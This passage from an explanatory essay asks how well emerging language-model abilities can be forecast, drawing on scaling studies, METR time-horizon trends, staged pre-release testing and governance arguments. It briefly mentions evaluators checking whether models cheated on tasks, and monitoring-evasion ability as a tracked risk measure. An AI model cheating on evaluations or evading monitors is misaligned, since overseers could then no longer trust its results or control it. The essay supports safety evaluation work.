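- Scores stayed flat and then climbed steeply.

Lourie and colleagues found a regular curve for 39% of tasks. They did not use those curves to predict the performance of a held-out larger model, so the 39% does not measure how often such forecasts succeed.

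Some of the irregularity also came from the way people ran the tests. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups both used. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one group's scores rose and fell while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups had offered different numbers of answer choices. On a test of yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed no trend, but its models covered only a narrow range of losses. The other group's models covered a wider range, and their results showed a clearer trend.

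The relationship between loss and test scores can even depend on the text used to measure the loss. At the same loss on C4, a collection of web pages, models trained on the RedPajama dataset scored higher on a reading comprehension test than models trained on C4. At the same loss on computer code, the models trained on C4 scored higher.

Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may remove some of these problems. They point out that neural networks were once notoriously difficult to train, but that training them became routine as people learned how.

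### Luck between training runs

Most scaling studies train one model of each size, or a few at most. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models of each size that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the training data.

Researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes the results formed two groups, one of models that did well on the longer sums and one of models that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs increased gradually, but the most common score jumped.

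An invented example shows how this happens:

| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Most likely result of one run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Failure |
| 2 | 20% | Failure |
| 3 | 45% | Failure |
| 4 | 70% | Success |
| 5 | 90% | Success |

If a researcher trains one model of each size, the most likely outcome is three failures followed by two successes. The ability then seems to appear suddenly at size 4, although the chance of success rises with size throughout. Someone who trained only the three smallest models would have a 42% chance of seeing no success. But with 20 runs at size 2, the chance of at least one success would be about 99%.

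This explanation differs from the argument that jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Zhao and colleagues also measured the highest loss on any token in the correct answer, which changes continuously, and still found the two groups.

Training hundreds of large models would have cost too much, so the researchers instead made 80 copies of Qwen2.5, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, and gave each copy new random values in its last attention layer and its output layer. They then trained the copies on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, some copies scored near zero, while others scored 25% (the level of random guessing) or more. The copies near zero had not learned to answer in the required format. This split did not appear in the copies' loss on the training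 text, which formed a single smooth cluster. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around or above chance when trained on the same mixture.

Language models of the same size, trained from scratch, can differ in whether they learn a skill. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined ten training runs at each size of the Pythia family, using a single prompt that requires the model to continue a repeated sequence. At the smaller sizes, some runs learned to do this and others never did. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned it.

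Chance can still affect the results of larger networks. Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to turn statements into questions. The correct rule turns "The dog that can swim has barked" into a question by moving "has" to the front. A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary verb, "can", and produces an ungrammatical question. The training examples fitted both rules, but the test examples fitted only the correct one. Networks with three layers scored around 70%. With six layers, most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the cruder rule. A forecaster who extrapolated upwards from the 70% average would not have predicted these failures.

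A developer who can afford only one large training run may need to forecast the probabilities of different outcomes, as Bedau did for gliders in the Game of Life.

### Equal loss and equal ability

Forecasters could avoid some of these difficulties if loss reliably predicted ability. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. It compared each checkpoint's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to test questions.

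For models trained on the same data, the two losses followed one curve. Model size and the training settings they tried made almost no difference. Even the choice between Llama, which is a transformer, and Mamba, which processes text in a very different way, had little effect. Changing the training data, however, moved the whole curve:

| Model | Training data | Loss on general text | Loss on correct answers |
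|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 421 million parameters | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| Llama, 417 million | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Mamba, 421 million | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| Llama, 417 million | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |

The two Llama models had the same average loss on general text, but the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages chosen for their educational value, did much better on the answers.

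This is probably because the loss is an average. Suppose one model has a loss of 2 on textbooks and 3 on novels, and another has the reverse. If the test text is half textbooks and half novels, both average 2.5, but the first will probably do better on an exam. Models trained on the same data tend to be good at the same kinds of text, so their averages are comparable. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) also found that models with equal loss could score differently on particular tasks, and proposed giving more weight to the tokens that matter for each ability.

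The relationship between loss and task performance can stay the same when the training data changes. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that models of several sizes, trained with different methods of expanding the data, all fell on a single curve relating the two.

Even when two models are first trained on the same data, the one with the lower loss can do worse after further training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. A model with one billion parameters had a loss of 2.609 at a low setting and 2.706 at a high one. After fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on particular tasks, the version with the higher loss did noticeably better on reasoning tests.

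Even where the link between loss and test scores holds, forecasters can't rely on it to predict scores at lower losses than those already tested. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss had about the same scores on twelve tests. On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent, GSM8K and its Chinese translation), scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to climb.

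For the two multiple-choice exams, the researchers also measured the probability of the correct choice, and the threshold remained. This is compatible with the smooth curves that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found, because those curves describe the loss on the correct answer alone. One of their Mamba models never did better than chance on the ARC Challenge science questions, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the curve throughout.

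Du and colleagues also trained 28 models with up to 6 billion parameters on at most 500 billion tokens each. All of them stayed close to chance on the four harder tests, so these models alone would have shown no upward trend. Improvement depended on a model's loss rather than its size. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens, began to improve at the same loss threshold as one with 32 billion parameters. The smaller model's full training run took about 1/18 of the larger model's compute.

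Developers could therefore look for some abilities by training a small model for an unusually long time. They can't do this for every ability, because a small model's size limits how low its loss can go. The threshold of 2.2 comes from one body of text and one way of dividing it into tokens, so it isn't a general constant.

### Forecasts that start above chance

Forecasting is easier once the small models have begun to succeed. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski and colleagues at Apple skipped the loss and related scores directly to compute. Their formula is

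−log Q = A/Cᵅ

where Q is the score as a fraction, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each test. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that random guessing counted as zero.

Suppose that a model scores 50% and that each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q. The formula then gives these scores:

| Compute, relative to the model that scores 50% | Score |
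|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.4% |
| 1/100 | 6% |
| 1/10 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 100 | 84% |

The formula is smooth, but the score starts almost flat, rises steeply and then levels off. The steep part could in principle be forecast from the flat part, but the scores of very weak models are too noisy, and the Apple team used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. Their results don't show when a new ability will first appear.

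One group of researchers trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters. They also tried the more common two-stage method, which first predicts the loss on the answers and then converts it into a score. Its average error was about three times that of their other method, which they attribute to mistakes in the first stage carrying over into the second.

Two other groups used evidence from the model's own training run. A model that can't solve a problem may still be able to follow a good solution, so Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, had models read expert-written solutions. At each token, the researchers recorded measures such as whether the expert's next token was among the model's five most likely choices.

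In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network on 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted the scores for the rest. The team included Lourie, Hu and Cho, who had earlier found that only 39% of tasks scaled predictably.

| Study | Evidence used | What the researchers predicted | Tasks | Average error, in percentage points |
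|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations | Models with up to 6.7 times that compute | 12 | 2.0 |
| Patel and colleagues | First 80,000 steps of training one 7-billion-parameter model | The same model at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further on | 10 | 2.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | First 20% of each run, for models with up to 12 billion parameters | The other 80% | 66 | 2.0 |

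The errors look similar, but only the Apple forecasts could have been made before the larger model's training began. The other two methods could help a developer decide whether to stop a run early.

Errors also varied widely between tests. The Apple team's error was 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 on GSM8K. Patel and colleagues' forecasts were off by 0.1 points on MMLU but by 6.9 on another science test, OpenBookQA, where a simple curve fitted to compute was almost exactly right. On average, though, their forecasts had less than half the error of forecasts based on compute or loss.

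The network built by Hu and colleagues did better than the usual curve relating loss to scores, which had an average error of 3.56 points even when the researchers supplied the true future loss. Part of the improvement came from giving the network the probability of each token instead of the average loss, which leaves out useful information.

Small models can be more useful for comparisons. Patel and colleagues used models with 4 million to 90 million parameters to rank 25 training datasets for a model with 1 billion parameters. Even with about 1/100,000 of the larger model's compute, they ordered more than 85% of the pairs correctly. Matching that accuracy with the small models' test scores would have taken more than a tenth of the larger model's compute. A developer choosing between two datasets may need only their order, but someone worried about a dangerous ability needs to know how strong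 that ability will be.

### Fine-tuning and hints as early signs

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied the harder case, in which every available model still scores at chance. They found that fine-tuning models on examples of a task makes scores start to rise at a higher loss, so the ability appears in weaker models. With more examples, it appears in even weaker ones.

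They used this to predict when the ability would appear without fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model with different amounts of data and estimated the loss at which scores began to rise sharply for each amount. They then fitted a curve to those estimates and extended it back to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. They checked the prediction against larger models from the same family, with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

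The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one on all four tests. By leaving out their best checkpoints, the researchers also measured how far ahead the method worked:

| Test | How much more compute the first model with the ability had used |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

An error of 0.1 in the loss can mean a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems that the LLaMA 2 models almost never solved. They predicted that scores would start to rise at a loss about 0.15 below that of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. They estimated that reaching this loss would take a model with about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not test the forecast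 because they had no larger LLaMA 2 model.

Van Adrichem and colleagues developed the idea further by giving models hints during the test instead of extra training. They showed the model the first part of a worked solution, showed it the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model that had seen the solution influence each token. With half the words hidden, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ operations upwards scored above 7% on GSM8K, whereas scores without hints had stayed near zero until 10²² operations.

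Their formula assumes that help can replace training compute at a constant rate. Suppose showing a model another quarter of the solution raises its score as much as training it with ten times the compute. Then a model trained with 10²⁰ operations that sees three quarters of the solution should score about the same as an unaided model trained with 10²³. Researchers can estimate the rate by comparing small models, then use it to predict a large model's score.

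When fitted to Delphi models with at most 10²⁰ operations, using the stronger model's influence as the hint, this formula predicted the score of the largest model, which had 1,000 times as much compute, to within 3 points. The average error across nine choices of which smaller models to include was 3.3 points. It rose to 10.2 points when the fit used only one run at each level of compute instead of an average of several, as one would expect if chance differences between runs matter.

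The method also worked on several families of released models, which had been trained further after pretraining. An ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would solve nearly all of a set of competition maths problems, but it solved 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 percentage points. Hints reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3 across all the families and tests in the main comparison.

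These results are limited because the method needs worked solutions and only the Delphi models were trained as a proper series for studying scale. Some of the measured performance also comes from the stronger model. When the tested model received a lot of help, ignoring its own preferences even improved the scores.

The main comparison also left out cases in which even the largest model scored zero, because predicting another zero would have been trivial. But a safety team would want to know whether the method gives false alarms in those cases by predicting a score above zero.

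### No signal, or a signal not yet found

On GSM8K, better measurement of the small models made it possible to predict, to within a few points, an average score that had looked unpredictable from models with 1/1,000 of the compute. This did not require calculating in detail what the large training run would do. If computational irreducibility had caused these forecasts to fail, better measurement should not have helped.

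Someone who believes in irreducibility could reply that GSM8K happens to be a pocket of reducibility. Wolfram's theory allows for this but gives no way to tell in advance which tests are pockets. The failures of prediction depend on the training data, the number of answer choices, the text used to measure the loss and the number of runs. Statistical problems of this kind would arise whether or not training is irreducible.

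Some failures of prediction persist after better measurement. Du and colleagues still found a threshold on MMLU when they used a continuous score, and Snell and colleagues could predict results on CommonsenseQA only for models trained with less than twice as much compute. These results are compatible with irreducibility, but they aren't good evidence for it, because a system can change abruptly at a certain size and still follow a simple rule.

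None of these studies shows that a small language model contains no sign of an ability that a larger one will have. The addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues come closest. Single-layer networks perfectly learned sums of the lengths they had trained on, but failed on longer ones at every width tested. Highly successful runs first appeared with three layers, well below the depth at which most runs succeeded. Networks with fewer than three layers may have contained no sign of the ability. But if 200 runs all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 1.5%, and testing only the answers can't rule out a sign elsewhere in the network.

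Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning reveals an ability that the small model already has or speeds up a change that would otherwise come later. If it speeds up a change, the sign of that change is in how the model responds to training, and someone who tested only what the model can already do would miss it.

Examining a network's internals can reveal signs of a coming capability that test scores don't show. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) studied induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in a text. For example, a model that has read "Anna Novak" should expect "Novak" the next time it reads "Anna". Before a transformer can do this, it develops a component that looks back at the previous token. In 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds, the time when this component formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which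 they acquired induction. The warning typically came 975 steps ahead, about 15% of the training run.

Howe then tried to make the warning fail, using an artificial language in which looking back one token is useful even without induction. The component formed in all ten runs in which the network could not learn induction, giving a false alarm each time. A stricter rule that combined the component with other parts of the known mechanism gave no false alarms.

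Howe could design that rule because researchers already understood how induction works in small transformers. When nobody knows the mechanism behind an ability, such as finding flaws in software, a forecaster who sees no sign of it in small models can't tell whether no sign exists or they looked in the wrong place.

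## Forecasting from trends and testing at each stage

Forecasters and developers also use two methods that don't rely on small models. One is to extend the trend set by the most capable models of recent years. The other is to test each model at several points during development instead of predicting the result.

### The length of task a model can do

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It tracks a model's time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced as how long people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of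 success to the human time, and finds the horizon where the curve reaches 50%.

A model that completes almost all ten-minute tasks, half the two-hour ones and hardly any two-day ones has a horizon of about two hours. The times are how long a person would take, used as a measure of difficulty. The model usually works several times faster.

Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

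To extend this trend by a year, one divides 12 by 3.6, which gives 3.3 doublings, or a tenfold increase. The horizon would then be about 270 hours, nearly seven 40-hour weeks. But the forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave three values in January, depending on where the trend started: 196 days for models since 2019, 131 for models since 2023 and 89 for models since 2024. Starting from 27 hours, they lead to these forecasts:

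| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 460 hours | 8,000 hours |
| 110 days (3.6 months) | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| 131 days | 190 hours | 1,300 hours |
| 196 days | 98 hours | 360 hours |

A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so the two-year forecasts range from nine weeks of work to four years.

Someone who used the seven-month doubling time in March 2025 would have forecast about 7 hours for November 2026. The actual figure was nearly four times as high, although METR had changed the tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also underestimated progress, over a much shorter period. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her mid-January forecasts for 2026 already felt "much too conservative" a month later.

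An error in the current horizon matters less to a forecast than an error in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in those human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. Models currently improve by that factor in a little over four months, so such an error would shift any forecast date by about four months, however far ahead the date is. An error in the doubling time shifts later dates by more.

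METR's results give some support to researchers who blame forecasting failures on poor measurement. When METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, largely because its estimates for older models went down and those for newer ones went up. Only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more had been timed with people, and the times for the rest were estimates. The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

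### What a compute budget has bought

A trend can also describe what developers have achieved with a given amount of compute. For *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, researchers at Harvard and Stanford collected scores from about 7,000 versions of models dating from 2022 to 2026. For each of six tests, they fitted a curve for near-best performance, set so that 98% of models with a given pretraining compute score on or below it. At 10²⁴ operations, the curves give 83% on an instruction-following test and 54% on a set of hard maths problems.

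The researchers then checked whether a curve fitted to one period, usually three months long, still held in the next. On four of the six tests it did, to within two percentage points. For example, if 2 models in 100 were expected to beat the curve, between 0 and 4 did. On the maths problems, newer models kept improving on what earlier ones had achieved with the same compute. The researchers note that a new kind of training method could raise the curve on other tests too.

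The curve for near-best models was also more regular than the scores of models straight after pretraining, where a model trained with more compute often did worse than one trained with less. But the researchers compared two periods only at levels of compute that both covered. Their results support using the curve to predict later models within that range of compute, but don't show that it extends to models trained with more compute than any in the data.

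### Whether a trend is a coarse description

Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted a coarse description of an automaton only if it followed a rule of its own. The time horizon is also a coarse description, since it reduces a model's results on hundreds of tasks to one number. One possible rule for that number is that it doubles every 3.6 months.

By their standard, the rule fails because the doubling time has changed. The horizon leaves out things that affect its growth, such as how much compute developers buy and how much of their research AI does. Counting the cars in three-cell blocks of Rule 184 fails for the same reason. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on compute and AI's share of research, which might supply some of the missing variables.

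AI's contribution to research already seems to be speeding up progress. METR examined internal data at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. This one estimate persuaded Lifland, Halstead and colleagues to bring their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Previously, the most bullish of them gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

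More than one trend can fit the published scores. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted them and found that they also matched a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump alone would keep later models a fixed amount above the old trend, but faster growth would widen the gap every month. People who agree on every score so far can still make very different forecasts.

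The trend is more like the approximate coarse rules that Weeks, Polack and Stepney accepted. Such rules are sometimes wrong but can be more informative than the exact ones. The three researchers could check their rules on many starting rows, but forecasters have only one history of AI. Someone who shares Wolfram's view might call the trend a pocket of reducibility and add that one of his Turing machines gave the right answer for every number up to 62 and the wrong one for 63.

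Even a perfect forecast of the horizon would help little in predicting a particular new ability. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon does not show which tasks are in each group. Learning to exploit a new kind of software flaw might change a model's results on one or two of 228 tasks, which would hardly change the horizon.

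Abilities outside the task set may follow a different trend. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, but its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capability index both fell short of the standard the research group expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from that index with figures for real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

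### Testing the model itself

A developer who wants to know about one particular ability can train a model part of the way, or train one somewhat larger than the last, then test it for that ability and decide whether to continue. Computational irreducibility doesn't prevent this, because the developer has already run the system and doesn't need a shortcut to predict its behavior.

The last of these tests usually come just before release. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 at that stage and judged it a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. METR still thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

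Developers also need to decide when to stop and test. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A company that reached a limit would go no further until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but saw three drawbacks in a limit based on loss. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, summarises them. Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, and developers can change it by rearranging their training or the format of the test. A limit on loss might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

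Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models illustrate the first drawback. The last column is a general index of capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If OpenAI had stopped for tests only when the loss fell by 0.02, it would have tested GPT-4.5 and missed the much larger gains in o1 and o3. Anthropic therefore wants to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

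The last of these is difficult to use as a trigger. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times spans this threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has.

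### A step change between tests

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that current tests would catch a sudden change in advance. His example is Anthropic's assessment of biological risk. Teams of experts did an exercise with Mythos 5.2, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it. The equivalent estimate for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model hadn't crossed the higher of the company's two biology thresholds, but wants to know what result would have counted as crossing it.

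He thinks such decisions are based on "vibes", though most of them turn out well. The experts found that the model still made subtle errors of judgement, such as overestimating how new an idea was. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way round such weaknesses. Users could do this after testing ends, by learning to get more out of a model whose parameters haven't changed. If the change comes from training, regular checks may still give little warning, as in the automaton whose outcome became readable only late in the run.

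A model's abilities can also exceed what a test can measure. In May 2026, METR warned that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to check whether the model cheated. Researchers who stress measurement would also want the tests at each stage to record near misses and rare successes.

### Acting on incomplete evidence

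Tests may give only short notice of a dangerous capability, so regulators have to decide how much evidence to wait for before acting. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that regulators should be ready to act early, accept incomplete information, and revise their rules as they learn more. For example, they might tighten a safety standard as soon as interim results from red-teaming (attempts by testers to provoke harmful behaviour) point to a dangerous capability.

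Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen reason that the harm from delay can grow much faster than the burden of precaution. If a fault spreads between connected systems and the damage doubles every week, waiting four weeks makes the damage sixteen times as large, while four weeks of extra safeguards cost only four times as much as one week. Critics of precautionary rules object that these rules sacrifice the benefits of a technology to avoid uncertain harms. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen reply that the case for early action depends on how quickly harm could spread, so it is weaker for an AI system with few connections to others.

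They also criticise the European Union's AI Act for defining systemic risk in terms of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, which in their view largely ignores risks that nobody can foresee. Their evidence of unpredictability includes OpenAI's o3, which solved over 25% of a set of research-level maths problems when earlier models had solved 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain too hard for AI for several years. This failed forecast does not show that a better one was impossible, but the policy argument requires only that forecasts are unreliable now and that acting late can be very harmful.

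### The same tests for different reasons

People who think new capabilities are impossible to predict can support staged testing because they see no other way to find out what a model can do. People who think prediction is only hard can also support it, because each test lets them measure the large errors in their forecasts.

A developer who thinks prediction is hard can use forecasts to choose which tests to prepare and how far apart to space them. If forecasts of one ability have been accurate over a tenfold increase in compute, the developer might wait longer before testing that ability again. The developer would also spend money on better forecasts, for example by training several small models of each size.

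Someone who thinks prediction is impossible would never accept a reassuring forecast as a reason for a longer gap between tests. They would want small steps and a broad search for unexpected abilities. But they can't say how small a step is safe, since the spin model with seven basic states changes between grids 84 and 85 spins wide. On their view, a model that passes today's tests could gain a dangerous ability at the next step. They therefore have more reason to restrict what a model can access during testing and, before training resumes, to have a way to shut it down.

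The disagreement matters most before a large training run begins, when there is no model to test. A developer who puts some trust in forecasts can consider how likely a dangerous ability is and how wrong similar estimates have been. One who thinks such estimates are worthless has to decide without them whether to start the run, and planning to test the model later doesn't help with that decision.
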